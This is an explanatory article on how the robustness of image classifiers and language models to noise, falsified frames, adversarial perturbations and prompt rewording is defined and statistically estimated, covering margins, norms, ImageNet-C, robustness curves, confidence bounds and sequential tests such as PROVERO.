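# Robustness of machine learning models to noisy, falsified and adversarial inputs, and its statistical estimation

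## What does it mean for a model to be robust?

A machine learning model is robust to the degree that it keeps working when something disturbs its inputs. The disturbance can be accidental, such as rain on a camera lens, or a deliberate attempt to make the model fail. International standards use a broader definition. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) quotes one that defines robustness as the extent to which a system can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so testers choose a kind of disturbance, limit its size and define failure in advance. They then run the model on a sample of such inputs and estimate how often it fails. Most of the theory was developed for image classifiers, and a classifier that reads road signs is enough to introduce the main ideas.

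### Scores, margins and failures

A classifier is a function. Its input here is an image, which for a computer is a list of numbers: a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 of them, for the red, green and blue of each pixel. Its output is one score for each kind of sign, and the sign with the highest score becomes the label. Write s(x, k) for the score of class k on image x, and y for the correct class. The margin is the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival:

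m(x) = s(x, y) − max s(x, k), taken over all k ≠ y

Suppose a model scores an image of a "20" speed limit sign 7.1 for "20", 5.4 for "70" and lower for every other label. The margin is 7.1 − 5.4 = 1.7. If rain shifts the two scores to 6.0 and 6.3, the margin becomes −0.3. The negative margin means that the model fails, labelling the sign "70".

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses the same margin with the sign reversed, so the model fails when the value is positive or when it is zero, which is a tie. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) still defines it that way. Webb and colleagues treat the margin as one example of a "property function", which can be any property that a computer can evaluate.

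That freedom matters because some failures are worse than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives two frequent confusions, a "20" limit read as "70" and a school crossing read as a cycle crossing. The second is fairly harmless, since both signs alert the driver, but the margin does not distinguish between them. A tester who cares mainly about speeding could state a narrower property, such as that the model never reads a speed limit as a higher one.

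Definitions of robustness also differ in what they count as "correct". Webb and colleagues compare the output with the model's own answer on the undisturbed image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, compare it with the true label, and they measure resistance to random noise only on images that the model classified correctly before noise was added. They reason, sensibly, that a model that misreads a clean sign and then misreads it the same way in the rain is consistent but should not be called robust.

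### Noise, falsified inputs and adversarial examples

Noise is disturbance of the input that nobody has aimed at the model, such as rain, snow, sensor grain or motion blur. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on 19,610 clean images of 14 kinds of road sign and tested it on signs in rain and snow at five levels of severity. Its accuracy in the heaviest rain was 57.9%.

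A falsified input has false content, though the image itself may be perfectly sharp. In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, Peri and Wool (2024) used a test car whose camera sends its frames over an internal network. They showed that an intruder on that network could insert forged pictures of stop signs into the stream, and that a standard object detector labelled them as stop signs. Because the detector labelled the pictures correctly, the tester can't identify the failure from the margin on the forged image and has to define failure by what is on the road, as a "stop" output where there is no stop sign. Replay is subtler because each frame is genuine and only its timing is false. In driving simulations, *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) replaced live frames with seven seconds of footage that the same camera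 had recorded earlier.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a limit on the size of the change, to cause the model to fail. It differs from noise because the attacker searches the allowed changes for one that makes the model fail. On a real road sign, the change may be printed stickers.

A model that resists one of these may not resist another. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also trained a network specifically against small adversarial changes, and in the heaviest rain it scored 54.0%, slightly below the ordinary network's 57.9%. An attack that fools a classifier may also fail against a complete car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sticker attacks on four commercial car models. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against academic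 models, but on the cars the attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle. One likely cause is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so an attack that hides a sign must succeed at every moment of the approach.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered and named adversarial examples in deep networks. They took an image, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they approximated it by using a standard optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label. They found an adversarial example close to every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. This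 contradicted the common assumption that a network which generalises well also gives the right answer very close to its training images.

The most important finding for testing is that changes found by search can cause far more errors than random noise of about the same average size. One small network misread 2% of clean handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 2.2%, while changes found by search raised it to 100%. A second network, trained on entirely different images, misread 5.9% of the altered digits, and 43% when the changes were enlarged to 0.1.

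### Norm and radius

The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm. A perturbation is a list of changes, one for each number in the input, and a norm is a rule that turns this list into a single number. For example, if three pixels with brightness from 0 to 255 change by +3, −4 and 0, the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm) is 7. The Euclidean length (L2) is √(9 + 16) = 5. The largest absolute change (the maximum norm, or L∞) is 4.

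The radius is the largest perturbation size that the test considers. With a radius of 4, this perturbation is inside the limit under the maximum norm and outside it under the other two. The norms differ much more on a full image. If all 12,288 numbers of a 64-by-64 colour image change by 4, the maximum norm is still 4 but the Euclidean norm is about 443, so a radius means very little unless its norm is also given. The radius also depends on the brightness scale. Many papers divide brightness by 255, and a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, then allows each value to change by at most eight steps on the original scale.

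Norms are sometimes a poor proxy for whether a change should matter. Tilting a photograph of a sign by five degrees, or taking it in heavy rain, changes many pixel values by a lot but leaves the sign legible. For such disturbances, testers usually specify an angle or a severity level instead of a norm.

### Two definitions for a single input

Let ε be the radius, δ a perturbation and ‖δ‖ its norm. A model has adversarial robustness at the input x if

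m(x + δ) > 0 for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

One failing perturbation anywhere within the radius is enough to break this. Probabilistic robustness needs one more ingredient, a perturbation distribution D from which to draw δ at random within the radius:

PR(x, ε) = P( m(x + δ) > 0 ), with δ drawn from D

Probabilistic robustness (PR) is the expected share of random perturbations that leave the output correct, and 1 − PR is the failure rate. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes four questions that researchers ask. Three concern the worst case: whether an adversarial example exists within the radius, how large the radius can grow before one appears, and which perturbation does the most damage. The fourth is how probable a failure is. Only the answer to the fourth depends on the perturbation distribution D, sometimes strongly. In PRBench, one network at a radius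 of 0.1 kept the right label on 61.65% of perturbations with uniform noise and on 44.2% with Gaussian noise.

A model can easily score very high on the second definition and fail the first. If a floor of 10,000 tiles has one tile missing, a blindfolded person placed on it at random will be safe 99.99% of the time, but a person looking for the hole will walk straight to it.

Szegedy and colleagues described the holes that neural networks have near almost every image as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling seldom hits. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes them to the networks' largely linear behaviour, and a toy calculation shows how much linearity alone can do. In this example, a grey image has 30 by 30 pixels, so 900 numbers, and moving any pixel by one step changes the margin by exactly 1, up or down. The margin starts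 at 112, and the radius is one step in the maximum norm.

If a coin toss decides whether each pixel's brightness goes one step up or one step down, most of the effects cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of √900 = 30 and wipes out the margin of 112 in about one draw out of 10,000, so the probabilistic robustness is 99.99%. An attacker who knows the harmful direction for each pixel can move all 900 that way and lower the margin by 900, so steps an eighth as large would be enough. The gap widens with the size of the image, because the random effect grows with the square root of the number of pixels, while the chosen effect grows in proportion to the number itself. Real networks are not linear, so this is a simplification, but in this example the failures fill one whole side of the space rather than a small pocket, and random draws hardly ever reach that side.

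Real networks show the same gap. PRBench includes a network trained with random noise on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It withstood 99.12% of random perturbations of radius 0.03, but its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of search methods, was 0.0%. A network trained on adversarial examples withstood 99.63% of the random perturbations and kept 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack.

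The definition a tester should use depends on whether someone is attacking the model. Webb and colleagues argue that most applications tolerate some risk, so a failure probability below a threshold is sufficient. Zhao adds that worst-case tests are often unnecessary where nobody is attacking. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places probabilistic robustness between average-case and worst-case performance, since it requires correctness under most perturbations but not all. These arguments are convincing for natural noise such as rain, but they don't apply to an attacker who searches for weak spots, so a high score on random noise does not support a claim about security. Neither the probabilistic nor the worst-case definition fits falsified inputs well, because a forged frame need not be close to the true one in any norm.

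### One input or the whole domain

Both formulas describe local robustness, in the neighbourhood of one image. A manufacturer wants to know about global robustness, over the whole domain in which the car will drive. The ISO/IEC 24029 series of standards draws the same distinction, but Wang and colleagues' survey found no agreed definition of global robustness.

The obvious candidate, local adversarial robustness at every possible input, is impossible for any useful classifier. If a model outputs "20" for some images and "70" for others, there is a boundary between them, and images right next to the boundary change label under the tiniest perturbation. One proposal in the survey lets the classifier decline to answer in a strip along each boundary. The statistical route is to average:

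G(ε) = the expected value of PR(x, ε), with x drawn from the inputs that occur in use

Zhao lists this as "total statistical robustness". It requires, in addition to D, the distribution of signs, roads and weather that the car will encounter.

### Estimating and proving

Nobody can compute the probabilities PR and G exactly for a real network, but they can be estimated statistically, meaning from a sample. If 3 out of 1,000 random perturbations cause a failure, the observed failure rate is 0.3%, but a second batch of 1,000 could easily contain one failure or five. Even a batch with no failures does not show that the true rate is zero. An estimate should therefore include its uncertainty, for example as an upper confidence bound, which is computed from the sample and is at least as high as the true failure rate with a stated probability, such as 95%.

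Formal verification instead reasons mathematically about all the perturbations within the radius at once, and either proves that none of them causes a failure or produces one that does. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition for such tools, which also has a road-sign problem set. The set combines three networks, three images per network and five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 in the maximum norm) into 45 questions, each with a time limit of 480 seconds. A tool earns points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time. A wrong answer loses fifteen times as many points as a right one earns, because verifiers, like other software, have bugs.

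A proof is stronger than any sample, but it covers only the specified set of perturbations. A network proved to classify a sign correctly within radius 3 may still misclassify it in the rain. A verifier may also run out of time before it reaches an answer. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of the verifier that later won the 2026 competition, using small images and six networks trained specifically for certified robustness. With 1,000 seconds per question, it left 2,994 of 60,000 questions undecided overall, and 14.33% for the hardest network. Sampling avoids this problem because each draw takes one run of the network, whatever its architecture.

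The two approaches overlap when random sampling finds a failure. The failing input is a counterexample, so it disproves adversarial robustness at that radius as conclusively as a verifier would.

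## Which noise should be injected, and how much of it?

A failure rate depends on the perturbation distribution, so a tester has to choose a distribution before measuring it. For pixel noise, testers mostly use one of three. Uniform noise makes every change between −r and +r equally likely. Gaussian noise follows the bell curve, so small changes are more common than large ones. Laplace noise has a sharper peak at zero than Gaussian noise and more extreme values. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, tested twelve image classifiers with all three at a radius of 16/255. One network, trained on small photographs in 100 classes, failed on 16.5% of the uniform perturbations, 24.1% of the Gaussian ones and 24.6% of the Laplace ones.

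Gaussian noise can be milder or harsher than uniform noise of the same radius, depending on its standard deviation. Uniform noise of radius r has a root-mean-square size of 0.58r. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of r/3 is milder, at about 0.33r. If the standard deviation is r and draws beyond the radius are clipped to it, the size rises to 0.72r, and nearly a third of the pixels change by the maximum amount. So testers also have to state the standard deviation and how they treat draws outside the radius.

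Independent noise on each pixel models sensor grain fairly well but most other disturbances poorly. Rotations need a distribution of angles instead, and fog, blur and compression need a distribution of severities. In a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing neural networks, ISO/IEC (2025) recommends noise that can realistically occur where the system is used, such as power line noise in heart recordings or background noise in speech.

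### ImageNet-C

The best-known collection of ready-made disturbances is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They wrote programs for 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
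- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test images. Some corruptions are harder than others at the same level, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the tested network's error rate for corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) the error rate of AlexNet. The corruption error is

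CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, in percent. If AlexNet's five error rates in fog add up to 350 points and the new network's add up to 210, the corruption error for fog is 60%.

ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, had an mCE of 76.7. On clean images it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so corrupting the images reduced its advantage over AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error rate before dividing, and found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

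Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average that weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but the benchmark weights all 15 types equally. An mCE is therefore not a failure rate for any actual place of use. For a car driven in Arizona, for example, frost is rare but counts as much as every other corruption.

Scores have improved greatly since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a vision model with 7 billion parameters, trained on images without labels. With a simple classifier on top, it scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, compared with 22.7 and 30.0 for two strong rivals. The measure is probably the mCE, though the results table doesn't label it. If so, the model makes about a quarter as many errors as ResNet-50 did. Small models still make many errors on newer collections. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small vision transformers at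 the highest severity. They correctly classified 47% to 51% of images on ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten different corruptions, and 41% to 43% on ImageNet-3DCC, a set of twelve.

New collections of corruptions are useful because a network can learn the particular corruptions it is trained on without becoming robust to others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not help with other types, and they discourage training on the corruptions in their benchmark.

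### Typos, paraphrases and prompt formats

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small pixel change, since altering one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Testers therefore use edits that should leave the right answer alone, or move it in a known direction. The CheckList methodology applies such edits automatically to a large set of sentences. ISO/IEC gives three examples:

- Swap neighbouring characters at random, and check that the output stays the same.
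- Add a random web address to the end of a social media post, and check that the output stays the same.
- Add a positive phrase to the end of a text, and check that a sentiment classifier does not become noticeably less confident that the text is positive.

These tests need no labels, because they compare the model's output before and after the edit. A tester can take 10,000 unlabelled reviews, introduce typos and count the changed verdicts. If 400 change, the observed failure rate is 4%. A model that calls every review positive would have a failure rate of 0%, so the tester has to measure accuracy separately. The third test does change the text's meaning, but the tester only has to know the direction of the change.

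Prompt formatting can affect the accuracy of large language models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises early results by Sclar and colleagues, who varied formatting details. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between formats. For GPT-3.5, the median spread over 53 tasks was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested whether stronger models are still sensitive. They edited questions from existing benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, in four ways: word-level changes such as typos and split words, padding with spaces or quotation marks, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. A language model judged samples of the edited questions, and human experts also checked the riskiest edits. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edit preserved all the crucial information. The table gives the loss of accuracy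 in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks, for four of the eight models.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Each number is the loss under the most damaging edit in its group, so a typical typo causes a smaller loss. Claude Opus 4.5 lost roughly 2% on one large benchmark from character-level typos alone. The small losses from paraphrasing may be misleading because, as Romanou and colleagues point out, GPT-4o may have tidied the questions and made them easier, which a hurried human user would not do. Both commercial models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results here are not its best.

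Small losses can still matter when people compare models. A single type of edit changed the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of the results into two parts. One comes from questions that are consistently easy or hard for the model, and the other from questions it gets right in some wordings and wrong in others. They call the second part's share of the total "brittleness". If a model always answers question A correctly and answers question B correctly in half of its wordings, the total variance is 0.1875. The wording accounts for 0.125 of that, so brittleness is two thirds.

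For some models, wording accounted for up to half of the variance. A very accurate model can reach this level with few errors. If it always answers 98 questions out of 100 correctly and the other two correctly half the time, its accuracy is 99% and its brittleness, the share of variance attributed to wording, is about 50%. Brittleness also includes any randomness in the model's own answers, because each test ran only once. The loss of accuracy is easier to interpret than brittleness.

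It is unclear whether better performance makes scores less sensitive to the prompt. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analyses 132,000 prompt variations and concludes that prompts with higher average scores also vary less when the style changes. But *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Cao and colleagues in which the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat had a higher average score than the 7-billion version but a slightly larger spread across prompts (0.156 compared with 0.133). These findings are compatible, since the first compares prompts and the second compares models. A tester can't assume that a larger model makes wording tests unnecessary.

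### Robustness curves

Testers often don't know how strong the noise will be in use, but they can try many levels and plot the model's error against the noise level. Levene and Harris (2026) do this in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, using Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is σ times the spread of each input feature. At σ = 0.1, for instance, a patient's blood pressure typically shifts by a tenth of its usual variation between patients.

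For each σ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, they repeatedly add noise to the test data and compute the mean squared error, or a counterpart of it for classifiers. They take the level that the error stays below with 95% probability and divide it by the error without noise. The result is a curve that starts near 1 and reaches 2 where the error bound is twice the original error. To summarise the curve, they fit an S-shaped function called the Gompertz function:

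f(σ) = d + (a − d) · exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

Here d is the floor, a the ceiling, b the steepness and c the noise level at which the error grows fastest. The "knee" is the point before c where the curve bends most sharply. Levene and Harris suggest the knee as the limit of acceptable noise for their classifiers, and the noise level that doubles the error as the limit for their two regression models, which predict numbers.

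With noise on every numeric feature, the error bound doubled at σ = 0.15 for a network that classifies handwritten digits, at 0.30 for a breast cancer classifier, and at 0.05 for a network that predicts cancer death rates from the calendar year. For a heart disease classifier, it was only 1.94 times the original error at σ = 1. The knee for the death-rate network came at σ = 0.41, where the error bound was already 17.6 times the original, so a knee is not necessarily a safe limit.

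Levene and Harris also rank the five data sets with a "robustness index", and the cancer death rates come out as the most robust. This is hard to accept, since that network's error doubles sooner than any other's. The index rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1, so it doesn't reflect how high the error climbs. The raw curves are more informative but also need careful reading, because the digit network starts with such a small error (0.014) that twice as much is still far below the heart disease network's error without noise (0.106).

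### When the distribution is unknown

A robustness curve varies the strength of the noise but keeps its shape. Wang and colleagues deal with an unknown shape by looking for the worst one. They choose a set of admissible distributions, all within the radius ε, and define non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR) as

NPPR(x, ε) = the lowest value of P( m(x + δ) > 0 ), over all distributions of δ in the set

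NPPR is conservative because, if the true noise follows any distribution in the set, the model's probabilistic robustness is at least as high as the NPPR. NPPR depends heavily on the choice of set. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, the worst of them produces an adversarial example, and NPPR becomes identical to adversarial robustness.

In practice, Wang and colleagues search a family of Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted combinations of several bell curves. A small neural network outputs the weights, centres and spreads. They draw coarse perturbations from the mixture, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image and squeeze them to fit within the radius. They train the small network to reduce the classifier's margin on the training images, keeping the classifier fixed. They then draw fresh perturbations for test images and count how often the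 classifier's answer stays correct.

Wang and colleagues describe the distribution as learned "from data", but the procedure learns only which random patterns harm this particular classifier. It uses no noise from a real camera.

Perturbations drawn from the learned distribution give much lower robustness estimates than uniform or Gaussian noise. At a radius of 16/255, a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10 kept its correct answer on 97.2% of uniform perturbations, 95.3% of Gaussian ones and 76.3% of those from the learned distribution. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%. The order was the same for the other eleven classifiers.

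However, the true minimum may be lower than this estimate, because the search can miss it. Noise that adapts to each image should do at least as much damage as noise with one distribution for all images. Yet in one comparison the network withstood 84.2% of the adaptive perturbations and only 73.3% of those from the single distribution, so the adaptive search clearly missed the worst case. The estimate is still useful as a warning that standard noise may overstate robustness.

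### Does synthetic noise predict failures in the real world?

All of these methods use artificial disturbances, which are easy to produce and control. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to such disturbances carries over to natural changes, meaning new, unaltered photographs.

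Taori and colleagues first had to separate robustness from general quality. Suppose model A falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on new photographs, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. B is still more accurate, but A lost less. The researchers used 78 ordinary models to fit a trend that predicts accuracy on new photographs from accuracy on the standard test. A model's "effective robustness" is its actual accuracy on new photographs minus the accuracy predicted by the trend. If the trend predicts 70% for A and 82% for B, A has an effective robustness of +5 points and B of −6.

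Robustness to synthetic corruptions and adversarial attacks carried over very little to natural changes. The main comparison used ImageNetV2, a test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural changes, and the gains were small and inconsistent.

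Hendrycks and other colleagues reached a more hopeful result at about the same time, with paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Their training method, DeepAugment, uses synthetic distortions. Taori and colleagues confirmed that DeepAugment, combined with a second method, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on these images. So training with synthetic distortions can help with some natural changes, even if a model's average score on such distortions is a poor predictor of its robustness to natural changes in general.

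Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, argue that how well a benchmark predicts natural robustness depends partly on which corruptions it includes. Two corruptions overlap if training a network on one also protects it against the other, and a benchmark full of overlapping corruptions counts the same weakness several times. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories and built benchmarks with equal numbers from each. Over five natural test sets, these benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.748 with natural robustness, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, a set of slightly altered image sequences.

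The improvement is modest. On ImageNetV2, the two older benchmarks had correlations above 0.85, whereas Taori and colleagues had found 0.24. The choice of measure probably explains much of this difference. Laugros and colleagues correlated raw losses of accuracy over 21 models without subtracting a trend, and a generally better network tends to lose less accuracy on both kinds of test.

The same caution applies to the newer evidence. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied models that label each pixel of a street scene, for example as road or pedestrian. They compared the models' raw scores under the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at severity 3, with their scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The overall correlation was 0.759, and they conclude that synthetic corruptions are a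 reliable substitute for collecting such photographs.

Their results for individual conditions do not support such a broad conclusion. Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well, with a correlation of 0.867, but the correlation was only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for synthetic brightness changes against real night scenes. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than synthetic fog did.

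Even a high correlation shows only that two tests rank models in a similar order. Every model could score 20 points lower in real snow than in synthetic snow, and the correlation would still be perfect. Synthetic corruptions are therefore good for comparing models and finding weaknesses with little effort, but estimating a failure rate in real fog requires photographs taken in fog.

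## How many noisy trials does it take to bound a failure rate?

After choosing a perturbation distribution, the tester has to decide how many perturbations to draw. In each trial, the tester draws one perturbation, runs the model, and records whether it fails. Like the toss of a biased coin, each trial has the same unknown probability p of failure, and more trials narrow the range of plausible values for p.

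### Estimates and bounds

The plain Monte Carlo estimate of p is the observed share of failures, p̂ = k/n for k failures in n trials. Its typical error, the standard error, is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Substituting p̂ for the unknown p gives a standard error of 0.17 percentage points for the earlier example of 0.3% from 1,000 trials. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials.

A common shortcut for a 95% upper bound is to add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, which gives 0.58% here. The shortcut assumes that p̂ follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when failures are rare. If no failures are observed, it gives an upper bound of zero, even though the true failure rate may be higher.

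The exact bound of Clopper and Pearson avoids the approximation. It is the failure rate U at which so few failures would be only just plausible:

P( at most k failures in n trials, if p = U ) = 0.05

For three failures in 1,000 trials, U is 0.77%, so the shortcut was clearly too optimistic.

To plan a test before seeing any data, testers often use Hoeffding's bound, which holds for every value of p:

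P( |p̂ − p| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

For the right-hand side to be at most α, n must be at least ln(2/α) / (2t²). An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence therefore requires ln(40) / 0.0002, or 18,445 trials. The number is high because the bound also covers p = 50%, where the results vary most. If p is about 1%, roughly 380 trials should be enough, based on the standard error. But an error of one percentage point would then be of little use, because it is as large as p itself.

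Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, had a strong reason to use few trials, because each one required running a formal verifier. The weights of a Bayesian network are random, so for each trial they drew a set of weights and verified the resulting network. After each trial, they computed a confidence interval for p and used it in a tighter bound, due to Massart, that needs fewer trials when p is far from 50%. For example, if the interval puts p below 2% with 99% confidence, their formula requires about 1,800 trials instead of 18,445.

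### When nothing fails

With no failures, the equation for the exact bound becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is close to 3/n because ln(20) is almost 3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A thousand trials without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3%, and 299 are enough to show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%.

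A test with no failures is weak evidence about rarer failures. Kaur calculates that a language model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully has a 59.4% chance of giving no harmful answers in a test of 520 prompts. The same calculation applies to tests on noisy images.

For very small failure rates, the rule of three requires too many trials to be practical. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that a claim of at most one failure in a billion needs about three billion trials without a failure. At three milliseconds per run, that takes 104 days for a single image, and even one failure raises the number of trials required. Splitting methods, which approach a rare failure in stages, can greatly reduce the computation needed.

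### From an estimate to a decision

Often the tester only needs to decide whether p is below a limit, such as 1%. The model passes if the exact 95% upper bound on p is below that limit. For a 1% limit and 1,000 trials, this allows at most four failures. A model with p = 1% has four or fewer failures in 2.9% of such tests and five or fewer in 6.6%, so allowing five failures would raise the rate of wrong passes above the permitted 5%.

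The test can also fail a good model. A model with p = 0.5%, half the limit, passes with four or fewer failures only 44% of the time. Failing therefore doesn't prove that p is above 1%. A model with five failures in 1,000 trials fails the test even though the best estimate of its failure rate is 0.5%.

With a fixed number of trials, the tester can reduce one error only by increasing the other. At 99% confidence, a model passes only if it fails at most two of 1,000 trials, and the model with p = 0.5% does so just 12% of the time. Running more trials can reduce both errors, as the table shows for a limit of 1% and 95% confidence.

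| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance that a model with p = 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 5,000 | 38 | 99% |

A tester who runs only the minimum of 299 trials will reject most models whose failure rate is half the permitted limit. Comparing two models takes more trials than checking one against a limit. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 trials on each model.

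### Stopping early

If a model fails on 30 of the first 100 perturbations, there is little point in running 4,900 more to learn whether p is below 1%. But the tester can't recompute the ordinary 95% bound after every trial and stop as soon as it drops below 1%. A model with p = 1% would pass such a test within the first 1,000 trials about 12% of the time, instead of at most 5%, because each check is another chance for a lucky streak to bring the bound below 1%.

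Sequential tests have stopping rules that account for repeated looks at the data. The field goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, and *Optimized Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers* (2026) lists quality control and medical trials as common uses. Wald's test compares two candidate failure rates, say 5% and 15%, by tracking how many times more probable the results are under 5% than under 15%. Each success multiplies this ratio by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and each failure divides it by 3. The tester accepts 5% when the ratio reaches about 20, which takes 27 trials if there are no failures, and accepts 15% when it falls to about 1/20. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) puts the expected length of such a test at roughly 58 trials, compared with 184 under Hoeffding's bound.

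**PROVERO.** Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, applied early stopping to neural networks with a tool called PROVERO. The user chooses a threshold θ, a margin η and an error probability α, and the tool answers whether p is below the threshold. Its guarantee is

P( "yes" ) ≥ 1 − α if p ≤ θ

P( "no" ) ≥ 1 − α if p > θ + η

Either answer is acceptable when p lies between θ and θ + η, so a "yes" is evidence only that p is at most θ + η.

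PROVERO uses the fact that a coarse question needs few trials. To tell whether p is below θ₁ or above θ₂, it draws

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/α)

perturbations and compares p̂ with a dividing point between θ₁ and θ₂. It begins with wide intervals on both sides of the threshold. If a test on an interval below θ shows that p is low, it answers "yes", and if a test on an interval above θ + η shows that p is high, it answers "no". Otherwise it halves the intervals and tries again. The final and most expensive test is on the narrow interval from θ to θ + η. Since each test could be wrong, PROVERO divides α by the largest number of tests it might run.

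With θ = 10%, η = 0.1% and α = 1%, a test on the interval from 10.1% to 55% takes about 100 trials, while the final test would take more than seven million. In Baluta and colleagues' example of a network with p = 30%, PROVERO answers "no" after 4,246 trials. Estimating p to within half the margin would take over 55 million trials by their formula.

The tests covered 38 networks, 33 trained on handwritten digits and five large ones trained on ImageNet photographs. PROVERO reached a "yes" or "no" in more than 95% of cases and needed 27 to 687 times fewer trials than plain estimation, depending on the settings. ERAN, a formal verifier, ran out of time on all five large networks, though a proof from ERAN would have ruled out even the rare failures that PROVERO tolerates.

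The 687-fold saving disappears against a better baseline. It was measured at θ = 0.01% and η = 0.1%, where PROVERO used 80,424 trials on average. A fixed test based on exact binomial probabilities meets the same guarantee with about 10,600 trials, by answering "yes" if there are at most four failures. PROVERO's bounds are loose enough to cancel the benefit of stopping early. At these settings, a "yes" only supports a failure rate of at most 0.11%, eleven times the stated threshold.

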